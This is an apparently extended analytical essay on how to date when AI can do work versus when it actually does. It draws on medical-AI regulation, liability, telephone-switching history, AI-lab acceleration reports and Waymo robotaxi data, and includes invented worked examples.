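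Approval doesn't show how much of the work AI does. MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays Without Radiologist Involvement* says that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, which describes what the system could do at a hospital that used it. AI's share of reports can also exceed its share of the work, because normal images are usually easier. Suppose a radiologist spends one minute on each of 400 normal X-rays and four minutes on each of 600 others. AI that reported all the normal ones would write 40% of the reports but save only 400 of 2,800 minutes, or about 14%.

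For the same reason, the number of radiologists is a poor test of whether AI reads images alone. If chest X-rays took up a fifth of radiologists' time, a saving of 14% on them would reduce total hours by less than 3%. A small rise in demand for scans could offset that reduction entirely.

### Where "three to five years" comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates three to five extra years for medical AI. This covers clinical integration and training as well as approval, so it is not an estimate of the delay from regulation alone.

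It is also not quite a deployment lag, because it starts when AI performs well in research, which may be well before the AI can handle the images and records of an ordinary hospital. If a feasibility clause required reliable work in such a hospital, it would be met later and the lag would be shorter.

The only source cited for the figure is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings essay by Goldfarb and Teodoridis. The figure predates Utah's pilots and the language models that doctors and patients now use. It is a reasonable rough guide to how slowly hospitals adopted earlier AI, but weak evidence about how long a new system will take.

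### Who pays when AI makes a mistake

Even when the law allows hospitals to use AI, they may not know who would have to pay for its errors. If an AI system missed a tumour, the patient might sue the radiologist who relied on the system, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it. Bengio and colleagues note that legal liability for many harms from AI remains unclear.

Utah's pilots settle part of the question of liability in advance. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Companies in the pilots must also self-insure or buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the clinical risks of AI.

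The named physician's position is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed. But in Doctronic's contract, the state agrees not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The physician therefore seems to have some protection from the licensing authority but none from lawsuits, which patients can still bring.

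Insurance can turn an uncertain loss into a known cost, but insurers need to estimate how often the AI will cause harm. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if the whole fee went on insurance, it would cover claims of, say, $1 million only if there were no more than one per 250,000 renewals. An insurer that relied only on the AI's record would need to see about 750,000 renewals without a claim to be 95% confident that claims were that rare.

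After 10,000 renewals without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which would cost $300 per renewal. An insurer would also consider other evidence, such as how often physicians' renewals lead to claims and how dangerous the approved drugs are. But the less it knows, the more it is likely to charge, and it may refuse to insure the AI at all. A very safe system could then be too expensive to use simply because it is new.

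Uncertainty about the law can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital could save $300,000 a year by letting AI read its X-rays. Its lawyers see a 50% chance that courts would hold the hospital, rather than the developer, liable for missed tumours, which would cost it $500,000 a year. On average the hospital would come out $50,000 a year ahead, but it might reasonably wait for courts to settle the question in a lawsuit against another hospital, and if every hospital waits, there will be no such lawsuit.

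A judge applying the conditional-deployment clause would have to decide whether "profitable" means profitable on average or profitable enough for a cautious hospital to take the risk. In this example, AI is profitable only on average. The uncertainty does not affect a feasibility clause about what AI can do, and an adoption clause stays false while hospitals wait.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

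These rules could delay deployment if developers raise their prices to cover claims, or speed it up if hospitals are more willing to buy AI because they know patients can claim from the developer. The directive leaves open whether a hospital was careless to rely on the system, which is a matter for national law. The directive would do little for a firm whose AI bookkeeper made an expensive mistake, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

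A 2025 Utah statute, S.B. 226, confirmed that companies are liable for consumer protection violations that involve AI. This makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but it does not determine how a doctor, a hospital and a developer should divide liability for a missed tumour.

### When the law speeds up deployment

Clear rules can also speed up deployment. A company that knows what evidence a regulator wants can start collecting it, and a hospital that knows its liability can buy insurance. Utah's office says that the state's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gave companies a defined path to offer them, though it also restricts what they may do. Utah now has pilots with several companies, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

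Proposals in Congress would go further. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would allow AI to prescribe FDA-approved drugs, though Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that this would apply only in states that also authorise the technology.

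A liability shield, which would protect companies from some or all claims, could speed up adoption further. It would also shift the cost of mistakes to patients and weaken the incentive to prevent them. Utah says its agreements provide no such shield. If a shield led hospitals to adopt AI, an adoption clause could be met earlier, but that would not be evidence that the AI had improved.

Utah's experience partly supports both sides of the debate about fast and slow diffusion. The state signed an agreement on AI prescriptions about a year and a half after creating its AI office, much sooner than someone who expects regulation to take decades would predict. But three months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. A legislature or regulator can remove a formal barrier quickly and still require supervision that prevents AI from replacing much human work.

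### How much of the lag is due to the law

Ines and Tom's feasibility clause applies "under the laws then in force", which affects the lag they will measure. Suppose AI is good enough to do half of the bookkeeping in March 2028, but the law requires a licensed human to check every entry until March 2031. Firms reach the adoption threshold in March 2036. Under their wording, the feasibility date is 2031 and the deployment lag is five years. If the clause ignored the law, the date would be 2028 and the lag eight years.

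Ines and Tom could ask both versions of the question. The three years between the two feasibility dates would be the period in which AI could have done the work but the law prevented it.

The law may have delayed firms' adoption of AI by less than those three years. If firms spent the time organising their records and training staff, they would have needed much of it anyway, and repealing the law in 2028 might have saved only a few months. If they did nothing until the law changed, repeal in 2028 might have saved the full three years.

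## Allowing for slow organisations and limited supply

Even where the law allows AI to keep the books, a firm may take years to hand them over. Bookkeeping affects sales, payroll, tax and banking, so changing how it is done means changing other work too. The firm may also have promised not to dismiss its clerks, or its supplier may have no computers to spare. Much of the disagreement over how quickly AI will spread is about delays of this kind.

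### Preparing a firm for AI

Suppose a wholesaler buys the AI system from the bookkeeping example. Some of its invoices are on paper, its sales and accounting programs number customers differently, and only the senior clerk knows which customers may pay late. Somebody has to put all this into a form the AI can use. The managers also have to decide who will approve the AI's payments and who will handle disputes with suppliers over them. Before they rely on the system, they will probably want to see it close the year-end accounts, which happens only once a year.

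A promise not to dismiss staff can also give a firm reason to wait. A clerk on the median wage costs an employer about $73,400 a year. A firm that has made this promise pays that whether or not AI does the work, so it saves no wages until a clerk leaves. If a tenth of the clerks leave each year and firms replace none of them, half will remain after about six and a half years.

This adds to the deployment lag only if the remaining clerks go on keeping the books instead of moving to other work.

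### Agents that work only in experiments

For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI to develop software. At seven companies, the most advanced everyday use was an assistant that helped people write or understand code. Four gave agents limited jobs, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one had several agents working together. Participants at four of the 12 companies described experiments that went beyond anything in everyday use.

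One of these companies, which works under safety regulations, built a group of agents that analysed possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. But safety work requires documented limits on how a tool can behave, and the company could not supply them for a system whose answers vary from one run to the next. Another company put its code-review agents into regular use and reported that they cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

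Participants described different kinds of obstacles. Models performed badly on companies' own programming languages and internal packages, which is a limit on what the AI can do. They also lacked information that was scattered across code, requirements and regulations. One participant said "the agents do not have all the information". This is an integration problem, because the same model might do the work if someone gathered that information. Some companies chose not to use better models because they would not let confidential code leave their premises, and instead ran smaller, weaker models on their own computers.

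Blaming slow adoption for all of this would overstate the deployment lag. Checking is the hardest obstacle to classify. People had to review the agents' output because automatic tests could not show whether it did what the company wanted, and reviewing became harder as agents produced more. If the output is usually right, the review is needed only because people don't yet trust the system, but if it is often wrong, the system cannot yet do the work alone.

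The interviews cannot show how common these obstacles are. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. They also relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work. The company with the most advanced use had one cloud platform and little old software, which fits the idea that older firms face more integration work, but this is only one company.

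### Dockworkers' contracts

A union contract can delay automation until a fixed date. Until 30 September 2030, the contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works with no human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and worker protections. On the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union, the contract has allowed employers to automate since 2008, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated.

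Automated equipment already works in California, so the eastern ban cannot be due to a limit on the technology. The ban may still cause less delay than it appears to, because an automated terminal is very expensive to build and some eastern ports might not want one even if the union agreed. A port that would have automated in 2027 is delayed by at least three years, but one that would have waited until 2035 is affected only if a later contract renews the ban.

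As with legal penalties, a conditional-deployment clause should specify whether "profitable" takes account of the strikes and lawsuits that would follow if an employer broke the contract.

### Shortages of chips and robots

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that on the feasibility date there are only enough computers for AI to do 1% of American bookkeeping. If that capacity doubles every year, AI will take about 5.6 years to reach half of the work, even if firms want to buy it sooner. If capacity triples every year, the wait falls to about 3.6 years. Bookkeeping also has to compete for computers with uses that pay better, such as AI research, so the delay could be longest for the lowest-paying work.

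A shortage can affect either date, depending on how suppliers respond. If they keep the price at $5,070 a year and put customers on a waiting list, AI still meets the cost condition and the wait is part of the deployment lag. If they raise the price to $80,000, AI fails the cost condition. The feasibility date then moves later and the lag looks shorter, even though firms don't get the system any sooner.

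Robots are harder to supply than software because someone has to build, deliver and repair each one. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. That delay would matter greatly for a clause about automating all human work but hardly at all for one about half of bookkeeping, since clerks do little physical work beyond filing papers and going to the bank.

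### Telephone switching

Telephone companies took most of a century to automate connecting calls. In the early networks, operators connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, did not finish replacing its switchboards until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

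A few small independent companies adopted Strowger's system early, especially for rural exchanges that were hard to staff around the clock. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. After another decade of testing, the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began to recommend them for large cities, where its engineers expected them to reduce the need for operators by 70–80%. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last exchange to convert was on Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents.

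The length of the deployment lag depends heavily on which dates are compared.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Strowger's invention, 1889 | Last exchange converted, 1978 | 89 |
| AT&T's recommendation for large cities, 1917 | Last exchange converted, 1978 | 61 |
| AT&T's recommendation for large cities, 1917 | Half of the network converted, in the 1930s | 13–23 |

The 89 years would be a poor estimate of the lag for most clauses. An invention that failed AT&T's trials did not meet the cost condition for a city exchange, and a clause with a threshold of half can be met without automating service for the last 2,000 people on an island. The third row is the closest to Ines and Tom's definition, but its 1917 date applies only to large cities. In small towns, automatic switching may not have been worth its cost until much later.

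#### Why AT&T took so long

Connecting calls was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who did not know a number. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T added letters to the numbers on the dial to let them dial the start of the name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or build new ones, and use newspapers, film previews and demonstrations to teach the public to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

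Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might automate nothing under these conditions. Each activity, such as billing, consists of a task of its own and a task that all the activities share, which here is connecting calls. Before the cost of equipment:

**cost of an activity = 1 − ½α × number of its two tasks automated − β if both tasks use the same technology**

Let α be the saving from automating both tasks, and β the benefit of having the two tasks fit together. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.3. The activity costs 0.70 when people do everything. If the company automates only the connection of calls, the cost rises to 0.80, because the new machines don't fit the old way of billing. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.30. Whenever β is more than half of α, automating the shared task alone loses money even if the equipment is free. The company then has to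 change everything at once, which requires more expensive equipment.

This helps to explain the slow start, but AT&T still needed six decades to finish after it had worked out how to convert an exchange. The Depression and the Second World War were too short to account for that. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of it to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 100 times as many subscribers as a town has about 10,000 times as many possible connections. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to possible connections, automation saves 100 times as much per subscriber in the city.

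Real costs probably rose less steeply, since most pairs of subscribers never call each other. But the order in which places converted fits the explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Places with a tighter labour market for young women, who did most of the operators' work, did not appear to convert sooner.

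If small exchanges waited because machines cost more than operators, then under a clause with a cost condition, that part of the delay was not deployment lag. AT&T's slow adoption is therefore weaker evidence that organisations resist profitable technology than the 89 years suggest.

AT&T's monopoly may also have slowed the conversion. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that it was the main cause, partly because regulation gave the company reasons to invest in equipment, and partly because Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to convert and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But government postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how fast competing companies would have converted.

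#### What happened to the operators

In cities with up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after dial service arrived. Those who remained still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. In such a city, a clause about automating local calls could therefore have been met while it was still unclear whether a clause about automating telephone operators' work had been.

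Overall employment would have been an even worse guide. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that later groups of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But the operators who were working when the machines arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

### Whether AI will spread as slowly

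Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they expect to happen only as fast as people and institutions can change. In one of their examples, factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

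Radiology seems to support this view. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training them. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out that radiologists are now in greater demand, although the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared for use. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and explain the results. Hinton's forecast was about reading scans, but his advice about training depended on when AI would take over the whole job. The listed products mostly help with parts of that job, so the case does not show that hospitals were slow to use AI that could do all of it.

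#### A gap of a day, or of years

*AI Timelines*, a debate from 2023, contains an early statement of the opposing view. Habryka moderated the three-hour written exchange, in which Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave medians for when AI would be able to replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. These dates are for when replacement becomes feasible, so the gap between 4 and 40 years doesn't reflect disagreement about how fast firms would adopt AI.

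Kokotajlo expected the gap between being able to automate the jobs and doing so to be about a day inside AI laboratories, and longer in the rest of the economy. Cotra had noticed that useful products were arriving late, with 2023 bringing roughly what Cotra had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought that AI could do much of the work that had made products slow to appear. Much of the difficulty also came from making products work for the general public. A laboratory that uses its own model avoids that problem, because its staff know the model well and can change their tools to suit it.

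Kokotajlo also admitted he had been wrong about how quickly laboratories would pursue the fastest route to AGI. Tedious practical work and a lack of conviction had held them back, and he thought these might be the main bottleneck for the next five years. This is a reason to doubt a gap of one day, because laboratories that were slow to build useful systems might also be slow to rely on them.

The exchange also considered the limited supply of chips. For a few years, companies could increase the computing power used in training by spending more on existing chips, but after that the chip industry would have to expand faster. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before companies reached this limit, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive afterwards. A shortage of chips can therefore delay the development of AI as well as its use.

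#### When AI does its own integration

The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that sufficiently capable AI could do the integration work itself. Telephone switches could not interpret spoken exchange names, so AT&T had to change the telephones and teach the public to dial. An AI that can read a clerk's emails and follow spoken instructions may require far fewer changes at a firm. It could also write the software that connects it to the firm's records and ask the senior clerk about the customers who pay late.

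But some steps take time no matter how capable the AI is. The table gives invented figures for the wholesaler, which carries out the steps one after another.

| Step | Months if people do the integration | Months if AI does what it can |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the system to the firm's software | 9 | 1 |
| Put the records in order | 6 | 1 |
| Change procedures and train staff | 9 | 6 |
| Run the system alongside the clerks for a financial year | 12 | 12 |
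| **Total** | **36** | **20** |

AI cuts the two technical steps from 15 months to 2, but the whole project still takes 20 months. The managers would have to accept less evidence to go much faster. They might accept less if the system had already closed the books of a thousand similar firms, which is one reason later adopters can move faster than early ones.

Also, not every firm has to reorganise. A new accounting company could build its procedures around AI from the start, and the wholesaler could send its books there and skip most of the steps in the table. AT&T's customers rarely had such a choice. The speed of adoption would then depend on how quickly customers were willing to switch, and they may still take years to move something as sensitive as their accounts.

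In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone develops what they call strong AGI, which would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, and that AI might go on failing at some mundane tasks.

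Both sides can therefore expect today's systems to spread slowly through ordinary firms, so evidence of slow adoption does little to show who is right. They still disagree, mostly about how soon much more capable AI will exist and whether institutions could still slow its spread once it does.

### Inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories should be the easiest place to test the claim about a very short gap. They have the best models, skilled engineers and a strong reason to use AI, and they don't have to persuade a customer. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that AI wrote most of Google's production code, the code that runs its products and systems, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole.

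Kokotajlo's prediction was about AI that could replace 99% of remote workers, so these figures do not necessarily refute it. If Gemini could not have made most of those changes correctly without help, the 88% reflects limited capability, and there is not yet any gap to measure. This is plausible because the agents in the research trials by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues could do the engineering but showed poor judgement about what to try. But a company whose rules or habits require an engineer to guide every large change would report a similar figure even if its AI could work alone.

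Other evidence suggests that laboratories are making serious use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but METR found that Anthropic's models were also improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. The acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and its estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has more than one plausible interpretation.

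Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described AI's contribution in terms closer to Anthropic's. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The interview appeared in late November, less than two months after the report. AI's contribution may have grown since then, or it may be large without making progress faster than before, for example if discoveries are becoming harder to find. The report is better evidence than his general remark because it addressed acceleration directly.

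#### Telling limited capability from slow adoption

A judge could test whether the AI needed human help with the 88% by having it redo some of that work alone. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 code changes in a week, 120 by AI alone and 880 with a human involved. The judge picks 200 of the 880 at random and has the AI make them again in a separate copy of the code, with no human guidance. Engineers then compare the results with the original versions without knowing which are which.

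If 180 of the 200 are good enough to use, the AI could have made about 912 of the 1,000 changes alone, and humans are involved mostly because adoption is slow. If only 20 are good enough, it could have made about 208, and the main limit is capability. The judge should also have the AI retry the failed changes with the background information the engineers had. If most of them then succeed, the earlier failures were due to missing integration work.

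Past records could help if the laboratory refuses to run the trial. If human involvement drops within days of a new model's arrival, while the rules for reviewing code stay the same, the old model's ability was probably the limit. If human involvement falls gradually between releases, staff are probably still learning to use or trust the current model.

The judge should weight the changes by how long they would take an engineer, since the 12% that AI made alone could be mostly small corrections. The human contribution to the other 88% could be anything from a one-sentence instruction to several days of rewriting. Some of those changes might already qualify under a clause that allows one hour of human help for every ten hours of work, so the laboratory would have to record how long people spent on each change.

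## Dating both milestones, with driving for hire as the worked case

Bookkeeping is one occupation, so a single pair of dates describes it fairly well. Definitions of transformative AI cover thousands of occupations with different obstacles. Firms might hand over software development almost as soon as AI can do it, while medicine waits for a change in the law and care work waits for an affordable robot. A forecaster can deal with this by dating each kind of work separately and then adding up the shares:

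1. Choose a threshold, such as half of all work, and divide the work into kinds that face similar obstacles. Weight each kind by its share of hours or pay in a fixed year.
2. For each kind, estimate the year when AI can do it (F), the year when AI can do it at no more than human cost (C) and the year when the law permits it (P). Leave out P if there is no legal bar.
3. Take the latest of these years and add L, the time firms then need for integration work.
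4. Put the kinds of work in order of date and add up their shares until the total reaches the threshold.

The third step gives:

**year when AI does the work = latest of F, C and P, plus L**

For the feasibility date, the forecaster skips L and adds up the shares by F alone, or by the later of F and C if the clause has a cost condition. If the clause also depends on the law, the forecaster includes P. A shortage of chips or robots affects C if it raises the price of AI, and L if it creates a waiting list.

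### An invented economy

The table applies the procedure to an economy with five kinds of work. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of work | Share | F | C | P | L | AI does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20% | 2026 | 2026 | No bar | 1 year | 2027 |
| Office work | 30% | 2027 | 2028 | No bar | 3 years | 2031 |
| Medicine and law | 20% | 2027 | 2027 | 2033 | 2 years | 2035 |
| Transport | 15% | 2028 | 2031 | 2030 | 5 years | 2036 |
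| Care and manual work | 15% | 2034 | 2038 | No bar | 6 years | 2044 |

AI can do 20% of all work in 2026 and 70% in 2027, so the feasibility date for half of all work is 2027. That year, AI does only the software work. It does half of all work in 2031, when offices have finished integrating it.

| Threshold | AI can do it | AI can do it at human cost | AI does it | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
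| 50% | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 4 years |
| 70% | 2027 | 2028 | 2035 | 8 years |
| 99% | 2034 | 2038 | 2044 | 10 years |

The deployment lag in this economy depends on the threshold. Someone who measured a four-year lag at the 50% threshold and assumed the same lag at 99% would expect AI to be doing nearly all work by 2038, six years too early.

Overlapping delays should not be added together. In transport, AI is too expensive for three years after it can do the work, and illegal for two. Prices fall while the legislature debates, so only the longer delay counts, and five years of integration then bring the date to 2036. Adding both delays would wrongly give 2038. Legalising driverless transport in 2028 would not change the 2036 date, because firms would still be waiting for lower prices. Integration can also overlap with the other delays. If hospitals train their staff before the law changes,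 L should include only the integration work that remains after the change.

Removing an obstacle may also leave the overall date unchanged. Without the legal bar, AI would take over medicine and law in 2029 instead of 2035. The deployment date for half of all work would still be 2031, because software, medicine and law make up only 40% of it, but the date for 70% would move from 2035 to 2031. Cutting integration in offices from three years to one would instead bring the 50% date forward to 2029 and leave the 70% date at 2035.

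These results are sensitive to the shares because software and office work add up to exactly 50%. If office work were 29% and care and manual work 16%, AI would be doing only 49% of the work in 2031, and the 50% date would move to 2035. Lifting the legal bar would then bring that date forward by four years. The delay is large because the procedure treats each kind of work as switching to AI all at once. If firms handed over transport evenly between 2031 and 2036, AI would gain the missing percentage point in about four months. A forecaster who gets a result this close to the threshold should divide the work more finely or model gradual adoption.

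Suppose F, C and P each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, independently of one another. The chance that all three arrive by then is 12.5%, so the median date for the latest of them is after 2030. It is better to draw a set of possible dates at random, run the whole procedure on them, repeat this many times and report the median result. The draws should allow for correlation between the dates, since a breakthrough that made AI more capable might also make it cheaper.

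If Ines and Tom each filled in the first table, they could see whether they disagreed about technology, prices, the law or firms.

### Models that separate ability from use

Some economic models make a similar distinction. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, multiplies two numbers to get the share of work done with AI. The first, m, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay. The second, d, is the share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI. If AI can help review contracts and lawyers use it for four in ten, d is 40% for that task.

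The paper puts m at 14% and d at 10% in mid-2026, so people do about 1.4% of US work with AI. It then follows three scenarios to the start of 2030, without estimating how likely each one is.

| Scenario for 2030 | m | d | Work done with AI | Work AI does outright | Annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 9% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 27% | 15.4% |

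If m measures what AI can do, then in the extreme scenario AI can do half of all work at the start of 2030 but actually does less than half. The paper's growth curves imply that in the substantial scenario, m passes 12% in late 2025, about four years before people do 12% of the work with AI. In the extreme scenario, the lag at 30% is about two years.

These lags are probably too short. The starting value of m is Anthropic's observed exposure, which leaves out tasks that AI could do but people rarely give to Claude, while the values for 2030 span the range of the 2023 ratings of what language models could speed up. Part of the rise in m therefore comes from the change of measure, and AI may have been able to do 12% of the work well before late 2025.

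Economic results also cannot separate ability from use in this model, because m and d affect the economy only through their product. GDP is the same when m is 30% and d is 40% as when m is 20% and d is 60%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about growth in 2030 but disagree about what AI will be able to do by then.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults separately what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight cognitive tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. On the paper's scale, these answers put m (ability) at 44%, close to its value in the extreme scenario, and d (use) at its value in the substantial scenario.

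Growth in the extreme scenario falls short of the 20–30% world growth in Cotra's definition. Cotra's clause could still be true, because it supposes that people use AI wherever that is profitable, whereas in the extreme scenario they still do 40% of the affected work without AI, even though the model assumes AI would make it cheaper.

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, by contrast, leaves out deployment delays but includes the effect of AI on later AI research. In its best-guess scenario, human investment alone would take about 12 years to raise the share of cognitive tasks AI can do from 20% to 100%. If AI also automates research and other work as it becomes able to, this falls to about five years. Slow adoption could therefore delay the feasibility date as well as the deployment date. If chip designers took two years to start using each new model, better chips would arrive later, and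 so would the AI that depended on them.

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results by eye, partly to allow for delays in training and deploying AI. This barely changed the median but raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20. The Anthropic Institute's model, by contrast, includes slow adoption but sets the path of m in advance, so slower adoption in AI research would not delay what AI can do. The invented economy has the same limitation, because its F dates are fixed.

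### Three clauses about driving for hire

Driving for hire, which here means taxis and ride-hailing, is a useful real case because AI already does some of it for paying customers. The leading US operator of robotaxis, or taxis with nobody at the wheel, is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Consider three clauses:

- Feasibility: "An existing AI system can do at least half of the work that US drivers for hire did in 2025, after up to a year of preparation in each city, with up to one hour of human help for every ten hours of driving."
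- Feasibility with a cost condition: the same, "at no more than the human cost."
- Adoption: "AI does at least half of the work that US drivers for hire did in 2025."

### What robotaxis can do

In 2015 Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, drove a blind man named Steve Mahan through Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By then, AI could clearly drive a paying passenger across part of a city. It was much less clear whether it could do half of the country's driving for hire, because success in one sunny, carefully mapped area is weak evidence of success elsewhere.

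The evidence is now much broader. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing its driverless service to 13 metropolitan areas. Herger's blog had reported the plan for Tampa in November 2025, so preparation there seems to have fitted within the clause's one-year limit. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September, its busiest month there.

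In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff assisted cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. The average ride covered 4.25 miles. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, 100 rides take about 28 hours, so the clause allows 2.8 hours of help. The four interventions would have to average more than 42 minutes each to exceed that. Remote assistance therefore almost certainly fits within the limit, unless the clause also counts the time staff spend waiting for requests.

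Freeways are a more serious problem. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after its cars entered work zones, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. It had also paused them for more than two months earlier in the year, resuming at the end of July.

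If the cars cannot reliably recognise a work zone, they cannot yet do that part of the job, and the delay from the ban belongs under F rather than with the legal delays under P. A clause that ignored the law would then still have to exclude freeway driving. Waymo's decision to stop in other states fits this reading, although a company might also stop to avoid further bans.

The clause requires only half of the work, and many city rides don't need a freeway. Waymo's own rides are an imperfect guide to how many city rides that is, because people making long trips may choose a human driver. The crash data are also hard to use. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. But the count includes any contact, however minor, so a judge can't compare it directly with ordinary statistics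 on human crashes.

September 2026 is a defensible date for the feasibility clause, since by then Waymo was operating in 13 areas with varied climates and could prepare a new one in under a year. A looser standard might allow February, when Waymo was already giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six areas, and a stricter one might require the cars to get through a winter in Denver first. But if "can" also requires enough cars to do the work, the clause has not yet been met, since Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

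### What a ride costs

Waymo does not publish its cost per mile, so a judge has to work from Alphabet's accounts, which combine Waymo with several smaller businesses in a division called Other Bets. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion, so it spent about $2.4 billion.

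If Waymo gave 8 million rides that quarter, about twice its total in California, the division's spending would come to about $300 per ride. That is far more than a typical taxi fare, but a poor estimate of the cost of a ride, because it includes research, expansion into new cities and Alphabet's other ventures.

The result depends mostly on how many rides the development cost is spread over. At the assumed scale, Waymo would carry passengers about 140 million miles a year, and every $1 billion of annual development cost would add about $7 per passenger mile. At a hundred times that scale, it would add about 7 cents. If the clause counts only the cost of running one more car, AI might already be cheaper than a human driver, but we can't tell from the public accounts.

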